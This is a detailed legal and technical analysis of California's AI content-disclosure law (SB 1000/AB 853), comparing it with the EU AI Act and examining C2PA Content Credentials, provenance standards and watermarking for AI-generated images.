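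### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks a generative system to enlarge a photograph from 400 by 300 pixels to 1,600 by 1,200. The system has to fill sixteen times as many pixels. An ordinary program averages neighbouring values, which gives a large, blurry picture. A generative upscaler adds detail resembling its training pictures, so a smudge on a car's bumper can become a number plate with crisp digits that the camera never recorded.

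The better reading seems to be that the provider should disclose, because the upscaler changes both the picture's size and what it shows, and only the change in size is on the list. The removal of "resampling" slightly supports this reading. The provider would argue that upscaling counts as "scaling", and that legislators must have had generative scaling in mind because the exception only ever applies to generative systems. But generative systems also do plain scaling, for instance when a chatbot runs code to resize a picture, so the exception has a use even if it doesn't cover invented detail. Still, the plain word "scaling" would give the provider a respectable defence.

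By contrast, colourising a black-and-white photograph probably needs no disclosure under the text. Adding colour is an ordinary way of changing it, and the shapes stay the same. One can object that a grey picture has no colour to change and that the system has to guess. It may give a soldier a green uniform when the real one was blue, and a viewer may then place him in the wrong army. A historian would probably want a disclosure, but the item makes no exception for guesses.

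A crop followed by generated fill is an easier case. A user trims a tall photograph of the underpass to its upper half, then has the system extend the street on both sides to make a wide banner. The added street is new scenery, which nothing on the list describes, so the banner needs a disclosure even if the provider argues that the whole operation merely changes the picture's proportions. One unlisted alteration triggers the duty, however many listed ones accompany it. The Act sets no minimum area, so even a narrow strip of generated sky needs a disclosure.

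Cleaning up a voice recording raises the same problem as upscaling. Some tools filter out the hum and leave the rest of the recording as it was. Others use the noisy recording as a guide and synthesise the speech afresh, so the output contains none of the original sound. If a passing lorry drowned out part of a word, such a system has to guess, and "fifty" may come back as "fifteen". The case for disclosure is stronger for this output than for upscaling, because all of the speech is synthetic. The provider would reply that the user asked for noise removal and got it, and that the list names results rather than methods, but the system has also replaced the voice.

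A person might run a real photograph through a generator just to give it an AI watermark. Whether the Act requires a mark depends on what the software does to the picture before adding one. If the pixels stay the same, the software has neither created nor altered the picture, and the provider does not have to add a disclosure. (The watermark also changes pixels, but it would be circular to count that as the alteration that makes a watermark necessary.) Many generators, however, compress a picture into an internal code and rebuild it, which slightly changes nearly every pixel.

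The text favours requiring a disclosure even when nobody can see the difference, because "altered" has no minimum and rebuilding is not on the list. One can argue that an invisible difference isn't an alteration in any useful sense. If a disclosure is required, the law puts an AI record in a photograph that is, for practical purposes, authentic, though the entry "altered" at least points to an earlier file.

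Several listed edits can also mislead in combination. For example, a photograph of a peaceful march might show a man waving to a friend. A crop leaves only his raised arm and a police officer, darkening turns the afternoon into dusk, and extra contrast hardens both faces, so the picture now seems to show a fight. The text clearly favours no disclosure here, although one could cite the word "minor" and the Legislature's stated concern about disinformation in favour of it. A statutory definition displaces the ordinary meaning of the word it defines, and this one has no condition about the edits' combined effect. The result is less strange than it sounds, because anyone could make the same edits without AI.

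### The European exception for standard editing

In the European Union, whether edited content needs a disclosure depends on the effect of the edit, not its name. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires makers of generative systems to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable way. The EU's other transparency duties began in August, but Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports an extension to 2 December for systems that generate synthetic content.

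The marking duty does not apply where a system performs an assistive function for standard editing, or where it does not substantially change the material supplied to it or the meaning of that material. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain both exceptions. They describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, and treat an edit as going further if it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Whether an alteration is substantial requires a case-by-case assessment.

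The table applies the Commission's examples and the readings above to the same edits.

| Edit by a generative system | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a person's skin colour | Probably exempt | Must mark |
| Extreme darkening that changes the meaning | Exempt | Must mark |
| Colourising a black-and-white photograph | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Generated fill to fit a new aspect ratio | Must disclose | Exempt |
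| Removing red-eye or dust spots | Must disclose | Exempt |
| Returning a real photograph almost unchanged | Probably must disclose | Exempt if the change is not substantial |

The two sets of rules conflict most clearly on skin colour. If a political campaign has an AI system darken an opponent's face in a photograph, the Commission's list requires a mark. In California, the provider probably doesn't have to include a disclosure, because the edit changes colour but leaves every shape in place. California is stricter on generated fill. The Commission's leniency there is a little surprising, because its description of standard editing excludes generating new content. The second exception, for alterations that are not substantial, fits the example better.

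California's list is easier to automate, since software can record that it cropped a picture but can't easily tell whether the crop changed the meaning. The European test addresses the harm more directly, but providers would have to apply it to millions of files that no person will look at. A company that serves both markets can comply with both laws by marking whatever either one covers, because California's exception removes the duty to disclose but doesn't forbid disclosure.

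### Existing disclosures after a minor edit

The list determines when a system must add a disclosure, but the Act does not address what happens to a disclosure already in the file. WITNESS (2026), a civil society organisation that helps people record and preserve audiovisual evidence, raised this in a letter to Becker on 17 August. Cropping a file breaks the cryptographic link to its existing Content Credentials record, but editing software can write a new record that refers back to the old one. WITNESS had reviewed records in circulation on major platforms and reported that such breaks, when no new record was written, were among the most common ways for content to lose its provenance, though it gave no figures.

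WITNESS proposed two amendments. The first would have added a sentence to the durability criterion. Under that sentence, if a covered provider's system "performs or enables" a minor modification on a file that has a disclosure, it would have to generate an updated disclosure that reflects the change and preserves a link to the original, as far as technically feasible. The second would have added the same requirement to the terms on which providers license their systems.

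The Legislature adopted neither proposal. The enacted durability criterion has no such sentence, and nothing else in the section mentions an updated or linked disclosure. The amendments of 21 August, four days after the letter, also deleted the licence term that WITNESS had wanted to attach its second proposal to.

But the gap is narrower than the letter suggests. If Example Labs' generator made flood.jpg and the user asks it to crop the picture, the cropped version is still content that Example Labs' system created. The exception for minor modifications most naturally limits only the word "altered", so Example Labs must make sure the new file has a disclosure too.

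The problem arises when the user crops flood.jpg with another company's AI system. A crop is only a minor modification, so the second company owes no disclosure, and Example Labs no longer controls the file. WITNESS's first amendment would have required the second company's system to replace the broken record. But it would not have covered the ordinary cropping tool in a phone's photo album, which involves no generative system. People probably crop far more images with such tools than with chatbots.

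## What counts as provenance data, and which standards qualify

Even a disclosure that survives cropping helps viewers only if their software can read it, so SB 1000 requires standard formats. It added a format condition to the definition of "provenance data", which large platforms must look for from January 2027. It also strengthened the existing rule that a latent disclosure must follow industry standards. The two conditions are worded differently, so a file could meet one and fail the other.

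### The old and new definitions

The table compares the definition SB 942 used, from the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), with the one now in force, from CalMatters.

| Aspect | SB 942 | SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Authenticity, origin, or history of modification" | "Origin" and "the history of modifications" |
| Location | "Embedded into digital content" or in its metadata | No condition |
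| Purpose | "Verifying" one of the subjects above | No condition |
| Format | No condition | "Compliant, or interoperable with, widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body" |

Suppose Example Labs keeps the full record for flood.jpg on its server and puts only an identifying number in the picture. Under SB 942, that record was not provenance data, because it was not in the picture or its metadata. Under SB 1000, it can be, if it is in a standard format. AB 2713, the companion law on platforms, is consistent with this change, since it covers data "embedded into, attached to, or otherwise associated with" content (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026).

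The format condition can exclude accurate information. If Example Labs writes the same facts into flood.jpg in a code that only its own software can read, they do not count as provenance data. A platform may ignore them, and the ban on knowingly stripping provenance data does not apply to them.

The change from "or" to "and" is awkward because a newly generated picture has an origin but no history of modifications. On a literal reading, its record would not be provenance data until somebody edited the picture. The Legislature can't have meant that. The sensible reading is that the information must cover any modifications.

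The new definition also omits authenticity. Suppose a news agency attaches a note to a photograph stating that its staff checked the picture and found it genuine. The note would have met the old definition because it helps verify authenticity, but it probably fails the new one because it doesn't mention where the picture came from or what anyone did to it.

The revised Act's section on latent disclosures does not use the term "provenance data". The February and March drafts connected the two by requiring licensees to include "provenance data that meets the criteria" for a latent disclosure, but the June amendments replaced that clause. A provider's latent disclosure therefore has to satisfy the separate rule on industry standards, but the text does not expressly require it to be provenance data.

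### The gap between providers and platforms

The mismatch that worried Becker arose late in AB 853's passage. In July 2025, the bill would have required platforms to label "any machine-readable provenance data" they detected, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee staff. CalMatters reports that later Senate amendments limited the duty to data that followed widely adopted specifications. Nobody changed the rules for AI makers to match, so a provider's private mark might comply with them and still never be shown to viewers.

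Becker's description of the gap was partly wrong, though. In a statement quoted by Assembly committee staff in June, he said SB 942 did not require embedded information to be "consistent - or interoperable with - widely adopted standards". But SB 942 did require a latent disclosure to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards".

Becker was right about interoperability, the ability of one company's software to use another's data. Two companies can follow the same accepted practices for building and testing watermarks and still be unable to read each other's marks. Assembly staff took a similarly loose view in 2025, writing that SB 942 "allows the industry to establish best practices" for identifying AI content. There was therefore a gap, but it was smaller than he described.

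His own first draft of SB 1000 would have made it larger by dropping the standards rule. The March amendments restored the rule in a stronger form, "compliant or interoperable with widely accepted industry standards", and in June "recognized" replaced "accepted".

### Two phrases for standards

Information counts as provenance data only if it fits "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". A latent disclosure must fit "widely recognized industry standards". The Act does not define any of these words or assign any agency to list the standards that qualify.

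The phrase for latent disclosures is easier to satisfy. Engineers can recognise a standard that few companies have adopted, and an industry standard can develop through common use without a committee. For example, Adobe created PDF and published its specification, and offices exchanged PDF files for years before the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) made it a formal standard in 2008. In 2007, PDF would have been a widely recognised industry standard but probably not a specification that a standards-setting body had adopted.

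The stronger argument seems to be that the two phrases mean different things. Courts usually presume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things, and the drafters already had the longer phrase in the bill when they reworded the shorter one in June. The argument for giving them the same meaning rests on the bill's purpose. Senate staff wrote that the new definition of provenance data was meant to ensure "the whole Act" was aligned and that platforms would decipher the information, an aim that would partly fail if providers could use formats that platforms may ignore. If the phrases do differ, part of Becker's gap remains, because a provider can comply by using a format that the industry recognises but no standards body has adopted, and a platform can disregard it.

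AB 2713 uses a third wording. It exempts platforms from acting on data that doesn't fit specifications "issued by" an established body, where SB 1000 says "adopted by". A body can adopt a specification that another body issued, so AB 2713 may be slightly narrower. The exemption is also odd, because SB 1000's definition of provenance data already excludes most data outside such specifications. AB 2713's drafters probably still had the old definition in mind, which Senate staff repeated in their August analysis of the bill, reproduced by CalMatters (2026).

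### C2PA's standing as a standards body

The C2PA specification for signed provenance records is the obvious candidate under both phrases. TechInformed pointed out in August that the Act did not name it, and SB 1000 doesn't either. The Legislature's findings call for law that is "adaptive and technologically agnostic", and a named specification could become obsolete while the statute still named it.

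C2PA is a coalition of companies and other organisations, with a steering committee drawn from its members. It is legally organised under the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation affiliate that provides a ready-made structure for groups writing specifications. Adobe, Microsoft and others founded C2PA in 2021. Google and OpenAI joined in 2024, although the Senate Judiciary analysis listed them among the founders.

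A company seeking to avoid the Act could argue that C2PA is too new to be "established", or that it is a group of firms promoting their own technology. It could also cite a September 2025 letter to legislators in which TechNet (2025) and other trade groups objected that C2PA's standards were "still being developed". That objection proves little, because most technical standards in daily use are still being revised. The groups also described C2PA's work as "industry-led standards", which tends to support treating C2PA as a standards-setting body.

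Supporters of the law also had C2PA in mind. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* predicted that AB 853 would speed adoption of voluntary standards such as C2PA's. On wide adoption, the Senate staff noted that OpenAI was adding C2PA metadata to images made by GPT-4o, and that Meta had promised to label images containing "industry standard indicators" of AI origin. Meta's announcement named C2PA among the sources of those indicators.

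The best argument that C2PA's specification qualifies is practical. If it didn't, very few AI-made pictures would contain provenance data in the legal sense, and the platform duties that start in January would apply to almost nothing. A court would be reluctant to conclude that the Legislature passed two laws on the subject that did so little.

### ISO 22144 and the other candidates

Publication by ISO would remove most of the doubt about C2PA's standing. The project to publish it is ISO 22144. According to *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, a notice from ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, the draft describes the technical aspects of C2PA's architecture, including how to create and process a record. At the time of the notice, the draft was on ISO's fast track, so a favourable vote would lead straight to publication.

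That has apparently not happened. In January 2025, ISO's *Authenticity of Information* listed the document as a Draft International Standard in its enquiry phase, when national members vote and comment. DIN's *Authenticity of Information* (2025), a project page from Germany's standards institute, gave the same stage. But by July 2026, DIN listed it as a committee draft, an earlier stage. Most likely, the fast-track vote did not produce a text the members could agree on, and the project went back to committee. A committee draft normally has to pass another vote of the full membership, so publication before the end of 2026 looks unlikely.

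ISO is meanwhile building on the unfinished ISO 22144. *Authenticity of information* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), describes a project to extend Content Credentials to PDF files "as formalized in ISO 22144". Committee voting on that extension closed on 27 August 2025. A provider that advertises compliance with ISO 22144 today is probably referring to a draft, which is weak evidence that ISO has adopted a standard.

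JPEG Trust clearly comes from established standards-setting bodies, but it is hard to call it widely adopted because few consumer products advertise support for it. The committee behind the JPEG image format developed it under ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which published its core part in 2025 as ISO/IEC 21617-1. Its design draws on C2PA's, and a provider might argue that a C2PA record is "interoperable" with it, but that wouldn't make JPEG Trust widely adopted.

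The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) is the news industry's technical standards body. It maintains metadata fields for photographs, such as caption, creator and date, which picture agencies and photo software have used for decades. One field records the type of source, and its permitted values include one for media made by a trained algorithm.

Watermarks have no equivalent standard. The Advanced Television Systems Committee, which sets American digital television standards, has published watermark specifications for broadcast sound and video, but it designed them to help television sets identify programmes, not to mark AI output. In June 2026, Assembly staff described only progress "towards developing standards" for watermarking images and video. If no standard is both complete and widely used, it is hard for a watermark alone to qualify as provenance data, even if it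 contains all the required facts.

### Four formats tested

Here is how the two phrases apply to four ways of marking flood.jpg. These results concern only format, and a disclosure must also contain the required fields and be durable.

| Format | Provenance data | Industry-standards rule for latent disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA record | Probably yes | Yes |
| IPTC metadata | Probably yes for an unedited file, doubtful after edits | Yes |
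| Proprietary watermark | No | Probably not |
| Published watermark with no standards body behind it | No | Only if the industry widely treats it as a standard |

IPTC metadata fits the definition of provenance data better than one might expect, because neither phrase requires a signature. The fields can describe a picture's source but are poorly suited to listing edits, so they may not count as information on "the history of modifications" once someone has altered the file. For latent disclosures, durability is a bigger problem than format, because unsigned fields on their own fall far short of the durability criterion.

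A proprietary watermark isn't an industry standard if competitors can't implement it, even if it is well known and already on billions of pictures. Its owner could better argue that the watermark is "interoperable". If the watermark holds a number that leads to a C2PA record, the combination arguably works with a recognised standard, provided that other companies' software, and not only the owner's website, can read the number and follow it to the record.

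Publishing the method removes the obstacle for competitors. Suppose a university releases the code for a watermark and six image generators adopt it. A court might well accept the mark as a recognised industry standard, as it might have accepted PDF in 2007. But the mark still wouldn't be provenance data, since no standards-setting body has adopted it. The remaining gap would matter most here, because all six generators could comply with the Act while platforms ignored their marks.

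The emphasis on wide adoption also makes it harder to introduce a better specification. No specification is widely adopted when it first appears, so a provider that switches to a superior format risks breaking the rule until others follow. The provider can avoid this risk by embedding both the old and new formats, which takes some extra work. The Legislature's findings favour the "continued development" of standards, but the Act has no trial period for new ones.

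### System provenance data and the unique identifier

A verification tool must output any "system provenance data" it detects in a file. The Act uses this term for data on a file's origin that is "not reasonably capable of being associated" with any one user. The data must also tell the reader what kind of device, system or service generated the content, or something about the content's authenticity. SB 1000 did not change this wording, but the definition now also requires a standard format because it builds on the definition of provenance data.

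In the record for flood.jpg, the entry "Imagemaker, December 2026 release" is plainly system provenance data, because thousands of people may use the same release. The identifier, 7f3a91c2, is harder to classify. A stranger couldn't link it to a person, but Example Labs may have a log that links it to an account. The Act doesn't specify who must be unable to associate the data with a user.

If an identifier is traceable whenever anyone, including the provider, can link it to a user, then it is not system provenance data when the provider keeps a log that makes the link. On the broadest version of this reading, one traceable identifier would disqualify the whole record, and the tool would not have to show even the generator's name. That would be a strange result, because the Act requires a unique identifier in every disclosure. Under the other reading, an identifier is traceable only if someone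 who has just the file could find the user. This reading fits the tool's purpose better, and it allows an ordinary random identifier to qualify.

A compromise is to judge each field separately. The tool would then show the provider, system and role but withhold a traceable identifier. This protects users without making the record useless, but the definition refers to data that "contains" certain information, which could mean a whole record as easily as a single field.

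How a provider builds its identifiers can determine whether they can be associated with a user. If Example Labs gives each file a random number and keeps no log of who received it, nobody can associate the number with a user. If it numbers files by account, so that 5521-0018 is the eighteenth picture from account 5521, a stranger who finds two pictures from that account can tell that the same person made both. If one of them is on a page under that person's name, the stranger can identify the maker of the other. An account-based identifier like this can therefore be associated with a user on either reading.

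For a very small provider, even the time recorded with a picture can identify someone. If a student runs an image generator that had only one visitor on 5 December, the student could use the server log to link a picture with that date to the visitor. The same date on a picture from a service with millions of users would reveal almost nothing about who made it.

SB 942 separately defined "personal provenance data" as provenance data containing either personal information or unique details of a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a user, such as a camera's serial number. The law barred detection tools from outputting it. Becker's February bill replaced the term with "personal information" in the rules for detection tools, and the March amendments deleted the definition.

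The deletion probably changes little for serial numbers and identifiers. The Act uses the definition of personal information in California's consumer privacy law, which also covers information reasonably capable of being associated with a particular person or household. The deletion may matter more for signatures. AB 853 excluded "information contained within a digital signature" from personal provenance data, and deleting that category also removed the exclusion. An illustrator who signs an AI-altered picture in her own name puts personal information in the file, and the consent rule for verification tools now covers that information.

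## How C2PA Content Credentials work and which requirements they meet

C2PA's format is the most likely to count as a recognised industry standard, but a provider that adopts it must still include California's required fields in the record and make the record hard to remove. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), released on 8 July, lists 2.4 as the current version of the specification. The rules on claims, hashing and signing described here come from version 2.3 (C2PA, 2026), dated 5 January. The rules on AI content come mostly from C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), which is guidance released on 30 July for version 2.4. The specification prevails if it conflicts with that guidance.

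### Building the record

Suppose Example Labs' generator, Imagemaker, makes flood.jpg at 14:03 UTC on 5 December 2026. Its software first writes a set of assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. One assertion lists actions, and the first action must be either "created", for a new file, or "opened", for a file that already existed. The software writes "created" for flood.jpg, along with the time, the generator's name and version, and a digital source type. The source type is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the term on IPTC's list for a picture made entirely by a generative model.

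Another assertion contains a hash of the file. C2PA calls this a hard binding, and an ordinary record must have exactly one. The hash covers the file's bytes, so it no longer matches if someone resaves flood.jpg at a slightly different compression setting.

The record normally sits inside the file, so adding it changes the bytes it is meant to protect. The software therefore reserves a space for the record, with blanks for the hash and signature, and hashes only the bytes outside that space. It then fills in the blanks without changing the length. C2PA recommends starting with 25 kilobytes of padding for the signature alone.

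The software may also leave ordinary metadata, such as a caption, out of the hash. C2PA advises including this metadata where possible, but even then the signer does not vouch for its accuracy. Example Labs should therefore put California's fields in assertions rather than rely on ordinary metadata.

Next comes the claim, a short document that ties the assertions together. It contains the name of the software that wrote the record, an identifier for this version of the file, and a list of the assertions with a hash of each. The software then signs the claim:

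claim = (Imagemaker, file identifier, Hash(actions), Hash(file-hash assertion))

signature = Sign(secret key, claim)

Because of this nesting, one signature protects everything. If someone changes "created" to "opened", the actions no longer match their hash in the claim. If they also update the hash, the claim no longer matches the signature. Only Example Labs can produce a new signature with its key.

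The claim separates "created" assertions, which the signer takes responsibility for, from "gathered" ones, which came from elsewhere (such as text a user typed). Since version 2.3, the list of actions may be among the gathered assertions, so a provider could put most of California's fields in a validly signed file without vouching for them. This might comply, because the Act requires only that the disclosure "conveys" the information, but a provider describing its own system has no good reason to do it.

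### Certificates and timestamps

A signature is useful only if the reader knows whose key made it. The record therefore includes a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to a named holder. The authority signs the certificate, and a more senior authority may vouch for the first, forming a chain up to an authority that the reader's software already accepts. Secure websites and signed PDFs use the same type of certificate, known as X.509 (C2PA, 2025).

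A signature without a trusted timestamp stops validating when the signer's certificate expires. If Example Labs' certificate expires on 1 March 2027, flood.jpg will validate in February but not in April. To get a timestamp, the software sends a hash computed from the signature to an independent time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. Someone checking the file in April can then see that the signature existed before the certificate expired, and the record can remain valid indefinitely.

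C2PA recommends a trusted timestamp but doesn't require one. California's durability criterion gives providers a strong reason to add one, because a signature that readers reject no longer protects the fields against tampering.

### The trust list and the conformance programme

Anyone can make a key and issue a certificate for it under any name, and signatures made with that key will be mathematically valid. C2PA therefore publishes a trust list, introduced in version 2.0 in January 2024, of authorities whose certificates reading software should accept on signed records. A separate list covers time-stamping authorities. Makers of reading software can also configure their own lists.

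C2PA calls a record "valid" if it is intact, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also leads back to C2PA's trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* includes a sample report in which the signature and file hash both pass, but the signing certificate is listed as untrusted.

Companies can have their products assessed under C2PA's conformance programme, which began on 4 June 2025. It covers software that writes records, software that reads them, and certificate authorities. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA warned in July that there was a queue.

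The Act covers every maker of a publicly accessible generator, and there must be far more than 31 such makers. It does not require a provider to pass the programme or appear on a trust list. A student who signs pictures with a home-made certificate can follow the specification correctly, although software that reads the records will report them as valid but untrusted. Signing this way probably satisfies the industry-standards criterion, because that criterion concerns the format. C2PA cautions that products outside the programme may not always work with others, so the student would have to test compatibility.

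Tampering is a bigger problem for the student. Someone could delete the student's record, write a false one and sign it with another home-made certificate in the same name. Both records would be valid but untrusted, so a stranger couldn't use a trust list to tell them apart.

### One picture in three programs

Suppose a user now opens flood.jpg in Brushwork, an AI editor from a second company, and has it add a stranded car. This is not a minor modification, so the second company must add its own disclosure. Brushwork checks Example Labs' record and then writes a new one whose first action is "opened". That action points to flood.jpg as an "ingredient", C2PA's term for an existing file used to make another.

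The next action is "edited". It is recorded with the time, Brushwork's name and version, and the source type used for pictures that combine existing material with generative output. C2PA also recommends recording which part of the picture changed, if the software has that information. In one of C2PA's examples, an AI tool removed a tree, and the record marks a 415-by-390-pixel rectangle where the tree was.

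Brushwork copies Example Labs' record into the new file beside its own. The new record contains a hash of the old one, so replacing the old record would create a mismatch. A third C2PA editor would add another record in the same way. Only the file hash in the latest, or "active", record should match the file's current bytes.

A reader of the new file can still check Example Labs' signature but can't recheck its file hash, because the new file doesn't contain the original bytes. Brushwork therefore does that check when it opens flood.jpg and writes the result into its own record. The reader has to trust that Brushwork linked the two pictures correctly and honestly. A dishonest editor could take the record from a real photograph and list it as the ingredient of an unrelated picture. Only someone who had the original photograph could check the connection independently.

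Neither C2PA nor California requires software to carry old records forward, though C2PA recommends it. An editor may redact individual assertions in an older record, for instance to protect a photographer's location, as long as it notes the removal, but it may not redact the actions or the file hash. Example Labs would therefore do well to put California's fields in the list of actions. This protects the fields from selective deletion, though not from an editor that leaves out the whole record.

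Finally, the user crops the picture in a phone app that doesn't support C2PA. The effect on the Content Credentials depends on how the app handles metadata it doesn't recognize.

| File | Records inside | Result of a check |
|---|---|---|
| flood.jpg as downloaded | Example Labs' | Signature and file hash match |
| After the AI edit | Both companies' | Brushwork's signature and file hash match; only the signature on Example Labs' record is still testable |
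| After the crop, if the program keeps the metadata | Both companies' | Both signatures match, but Brushwork's file hash does not |
| After the crop, if the program drops the metadata | None | No record found |

In the third row, the reader learns that something changed after Brushwork signed, but not what, because cropping the picture and replacing a face produce the same error. In the fourth, the reader can't distinguish the picture from one that never had a record.

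The chain can restart if the user later opens the cropped picture in another C2PA editor. In its general explainer, C2PA argues that whoever signs the next record "implicitly attests" to the crop, so viewers can still trust the file. This seems too generous, because the new editor receives only the cropped picture and can't detect what the phone program removed or whether anyone made other changes in between. If the earlier records are gone, the editor can record only that it opened a picture of unknown origin, unless a watermark leads it to a stored copy of those records.

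### Where California's fields fit

Most of the fields in section 22757.3 have a natural place in a C2PA record, although C2PA makes several of them optional.

| California requires | Place in a C2PA record | Status in C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name | Holder's name in the signing certificate | Certificate required, but the holder may be another company |
| System's name | Software name in the claim or the action | Required in the claim |
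| Version information | Version next to the software name | Optional in the claim |
| Time and date | Time of the action, supported by a trusted timestamp | Time of the action in the guidance's minimum for AI content; trusted timestamp recommended |
| Unique identifier | Label of the record, or file identifier in the claim | Both required |
| "Created" or "altered" | First action, together with later actions and source types | First action required; source type in the guidance's minimum |
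| Assistive purpose, from 2029 | None | Provider would need a custom field |

Recording the provider's name is simple if Example Labs signs its own files. If it pays a cloud company to sign them, the certificate may contain only the cloud company's name, and Example Labs has to record its own name elsewhere. C2PA permits custom fields, whose names begin with the company's internet domain, but other companies' software may not be able to display them. Extensions outside the core specification can also record the identity of people and organisations.

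When a chatbot passes a request to a separate image model, the chatbot's software may write the claim even though the model made the picture. The action has its own field for the software that performed it, and an optional AI-disclosure assertion can name the underlying model. A provider unsure whether the Act means the chatbot or the image model can therefore name both in standard fields. It must also include the version, which California requires and C2PA leaves optional.

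The time of the action records when the system made the picture, according to the provider's clock. The trusted timestamp uses a third party's clock to show that the signature already existed at a certain moment. The Act requires the time of creation or alteration, so a provider that signs the day's pictures in one batch at midnight can't rely on the timestamp alone. C2PA's date format requires a time zone, which removes an ambiguity in the Act.

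C2PA advises software to write a record at significant moments, such as when a user exports a picture, rather than after every step. A user who makes five AI edits over two days may therefore have only one record. That record can list all five actions with their times, which fits the Act better than giving only the time of export.

The identifier fits California's privacy rules well because each record's label contains a random number, which contains no information about the user's account. The number has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. The software may add up to 32 characters to identify itself, but a provider that used this space for account numbers would make the identifier traceable.

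A reader needs the first action as well as the source type to tell "created" from "altered". In one of C2PA's examples, an action that uses AI to enhance an existing picture has the same source type as a wholly generated picture. A first action of "created" with a generative source type corresponds to "created" in the Act, and "opened" followed by a generative edit corresponds to "altered". "Opened" alone doesn't show that a picture was altered, because software also writes it when adding information to a record without changing the picture.

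When a generator turns a pencil sketch into a photorealistic image of a street, C2PA lets the provider record the sketch as an ingredient. An ingredient can be the parent of the new file, a component placed in it, or an input that guided a model. If the sketch was only a guide, the provider can record the action as "created" and list the sketch as an input, so a later viewer learns that the image was newly created and that a sketch guided it. The provider still has to decide whether its system used the sketch as a guide or altered it, and C2PA has no precise test for that.

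The record can also include the user's prompt as an input. California law doesn't require this, and a prompt such as "my daughter Ana outside her school" contains personal information, which a verification tool is not allowed to display without the required consent. Providers therefore have little reason to include prompts by default.

C2PA has no obvious field for the statement about assistive technology. Its AI-disclosure assertion has fields for the model's type, name, identifier and scientific subject, and for the degree of human oversight. The oversight levels in Google's code for this assertion are "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated". A speech aid for someone with ALS and an ordinary voice generator could both be "prompt_guided", so this field can't show which one is assistive technology. A custom field could, but if every provider invents its own, readers won't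 recognise most of them. C2PA has until January 2029 to agree on a common one.

C2PA records can be embedded in common formats, including JPEG, PNG, MP4, MP3 and WAV, but not in some old ones, such as BMP. C2PA also allows a provider to store the record elsewhere and, if the file has metadata in the widely used XMP format, to put a link there. This matches the Act's option of a link to a permanent website. Anyone can edit the link, but each record contains the hash of its own file, so a link to another picture's record would fail the check. C2PA also allows a provider to save the record as a separate file next to the picture, but this would probably not satisfy the Act, because the disclosure must be "in" the content.

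### What a valid signature proves

As with any signed metadata, a successful check shows that the key's holder vouched for the created assertions together with the bytes the hash covers, but not that the assertions are true. If the certificate chains to the trust list, the reader also has good reason to believe that the holder is who the certificate names.

If Example Labs' clock is a year slow, for example, the company will sign a false date and the signature will still be valid, though a trusted timestamp would at least expose the discrepancy. If a bug makes Brushwork label the stranded car as a human edit, the signature protects that false label from tampering. C2PA says it does not judge whether the information is "true".

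C2PA's vocabulary is less helpful. C2PA defines authenticity in terms of facts that software can verify have not been tampered with, and its explainer describes a possible badge showing that a file and its history are "authentic and intact". The AI-made flood.jpg would qualify for this badge, but many viewers would take "authentic" to mean that there was a flood.

This limit matters less for California's purposes because the required fields describe the provider's own system, and the provider usually knows best which version ran and when. If the provider lies, no signature scheme can detect it, so the remedy is a penalty under the Act.

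### Tamper-evident or difficult to remove

The hardest requirement for signed metadata to meet is that a disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". C2PA describes its records as tamper-evident, meaning that changes to them are detectable. It also acknowledges that people can remove the records, and removal requires no key or special skill.

A provider could argue that being tamper-evident is enough. The criterion uses "or", and nobody can rewrite the record for flood.jpg and pass it off as Example Labs' own without the company's key, so tampering of this kind is surely "extraordinarily difficult". False records also do more harm than missing ones, so it makes sense for the law to focus mainly on tampering. As WITNESS told Senator Becker, a disclosure tied to a file's exact bytes cannot survive a crop unchanged. This fragility is deliberate, because otherwise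 Example Labs would be vouching for a picture it had never seen. The duty also applies only as far as is technically feasible, and no one has found a way to make metadata impossible to delete.

The argument from "or" is weak, because a lock that is "difficult to pick or break" normally resists both. SB 942 already required disclosures to be extraordinarily difficult to remove, and SB 1000 added tampering, so it would be strange if the addition had made removal irrelevant. Tamper-evidence also doesn't help with removal, because once someone deletes the record, the file has no broken signature to detect. The point about cropping is a sound reason for a signature to stop matching after an edit, but not for the whole record to be easy to delete.

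The provider's best remaining argument is that making the disclosure harder to remove is not feasible. But the Act's feasibility test applies to the disclosure, which need not consist only of metadata. C2PA's deployment guidance states that no single technique is sufficient and describes combining signed records with watermarks and fingerprints. California also has no safe harbour like Washington's, so a provider that relies on signed metadata alone probably meets the tampering part of the criterion but fails the removal part, unless it can show that adding a watermark to its kind of content is infeasible or would make the disclosure no harder to remove.

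## Invisible watermarks, alone and combined with signed metadata

Deleting the C2PA record from flood.jpg takes no skill, but a watermark is spread through the picture itself, so there is no separate block of data to delete. Adding a watermark is the obvious way for a provider to make its disclosure harder to remove. The main drawback is that a watermark holds little data. A C2PA record can run to many kilobytes, while the image watermarks discussed here hold between 32 and 256 bits, enough for at most 32 characters of ordinary text.

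### How a learned watermark works

Most recent watermarks use two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a picture and a string of bits and returns a picture that looks the same. For example, the encoder might raise one pixel's brightness from 118 to 119 and lower its neighbour's from 121 to 120. The decoder receives only the finished picture and estimates whether each bit is 0 or 1.

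Engineers train the two networks together by repeating these steps:

1. The encoder embeds random bits in a training picture.
2. Software damages the result in a random way, for example by cropping it, compressing it, resizing it or adding noise.
3. The decoder guesses the bits from the damaged picture.
4. The training program adjusts both networks to make wrong guesses rarer.

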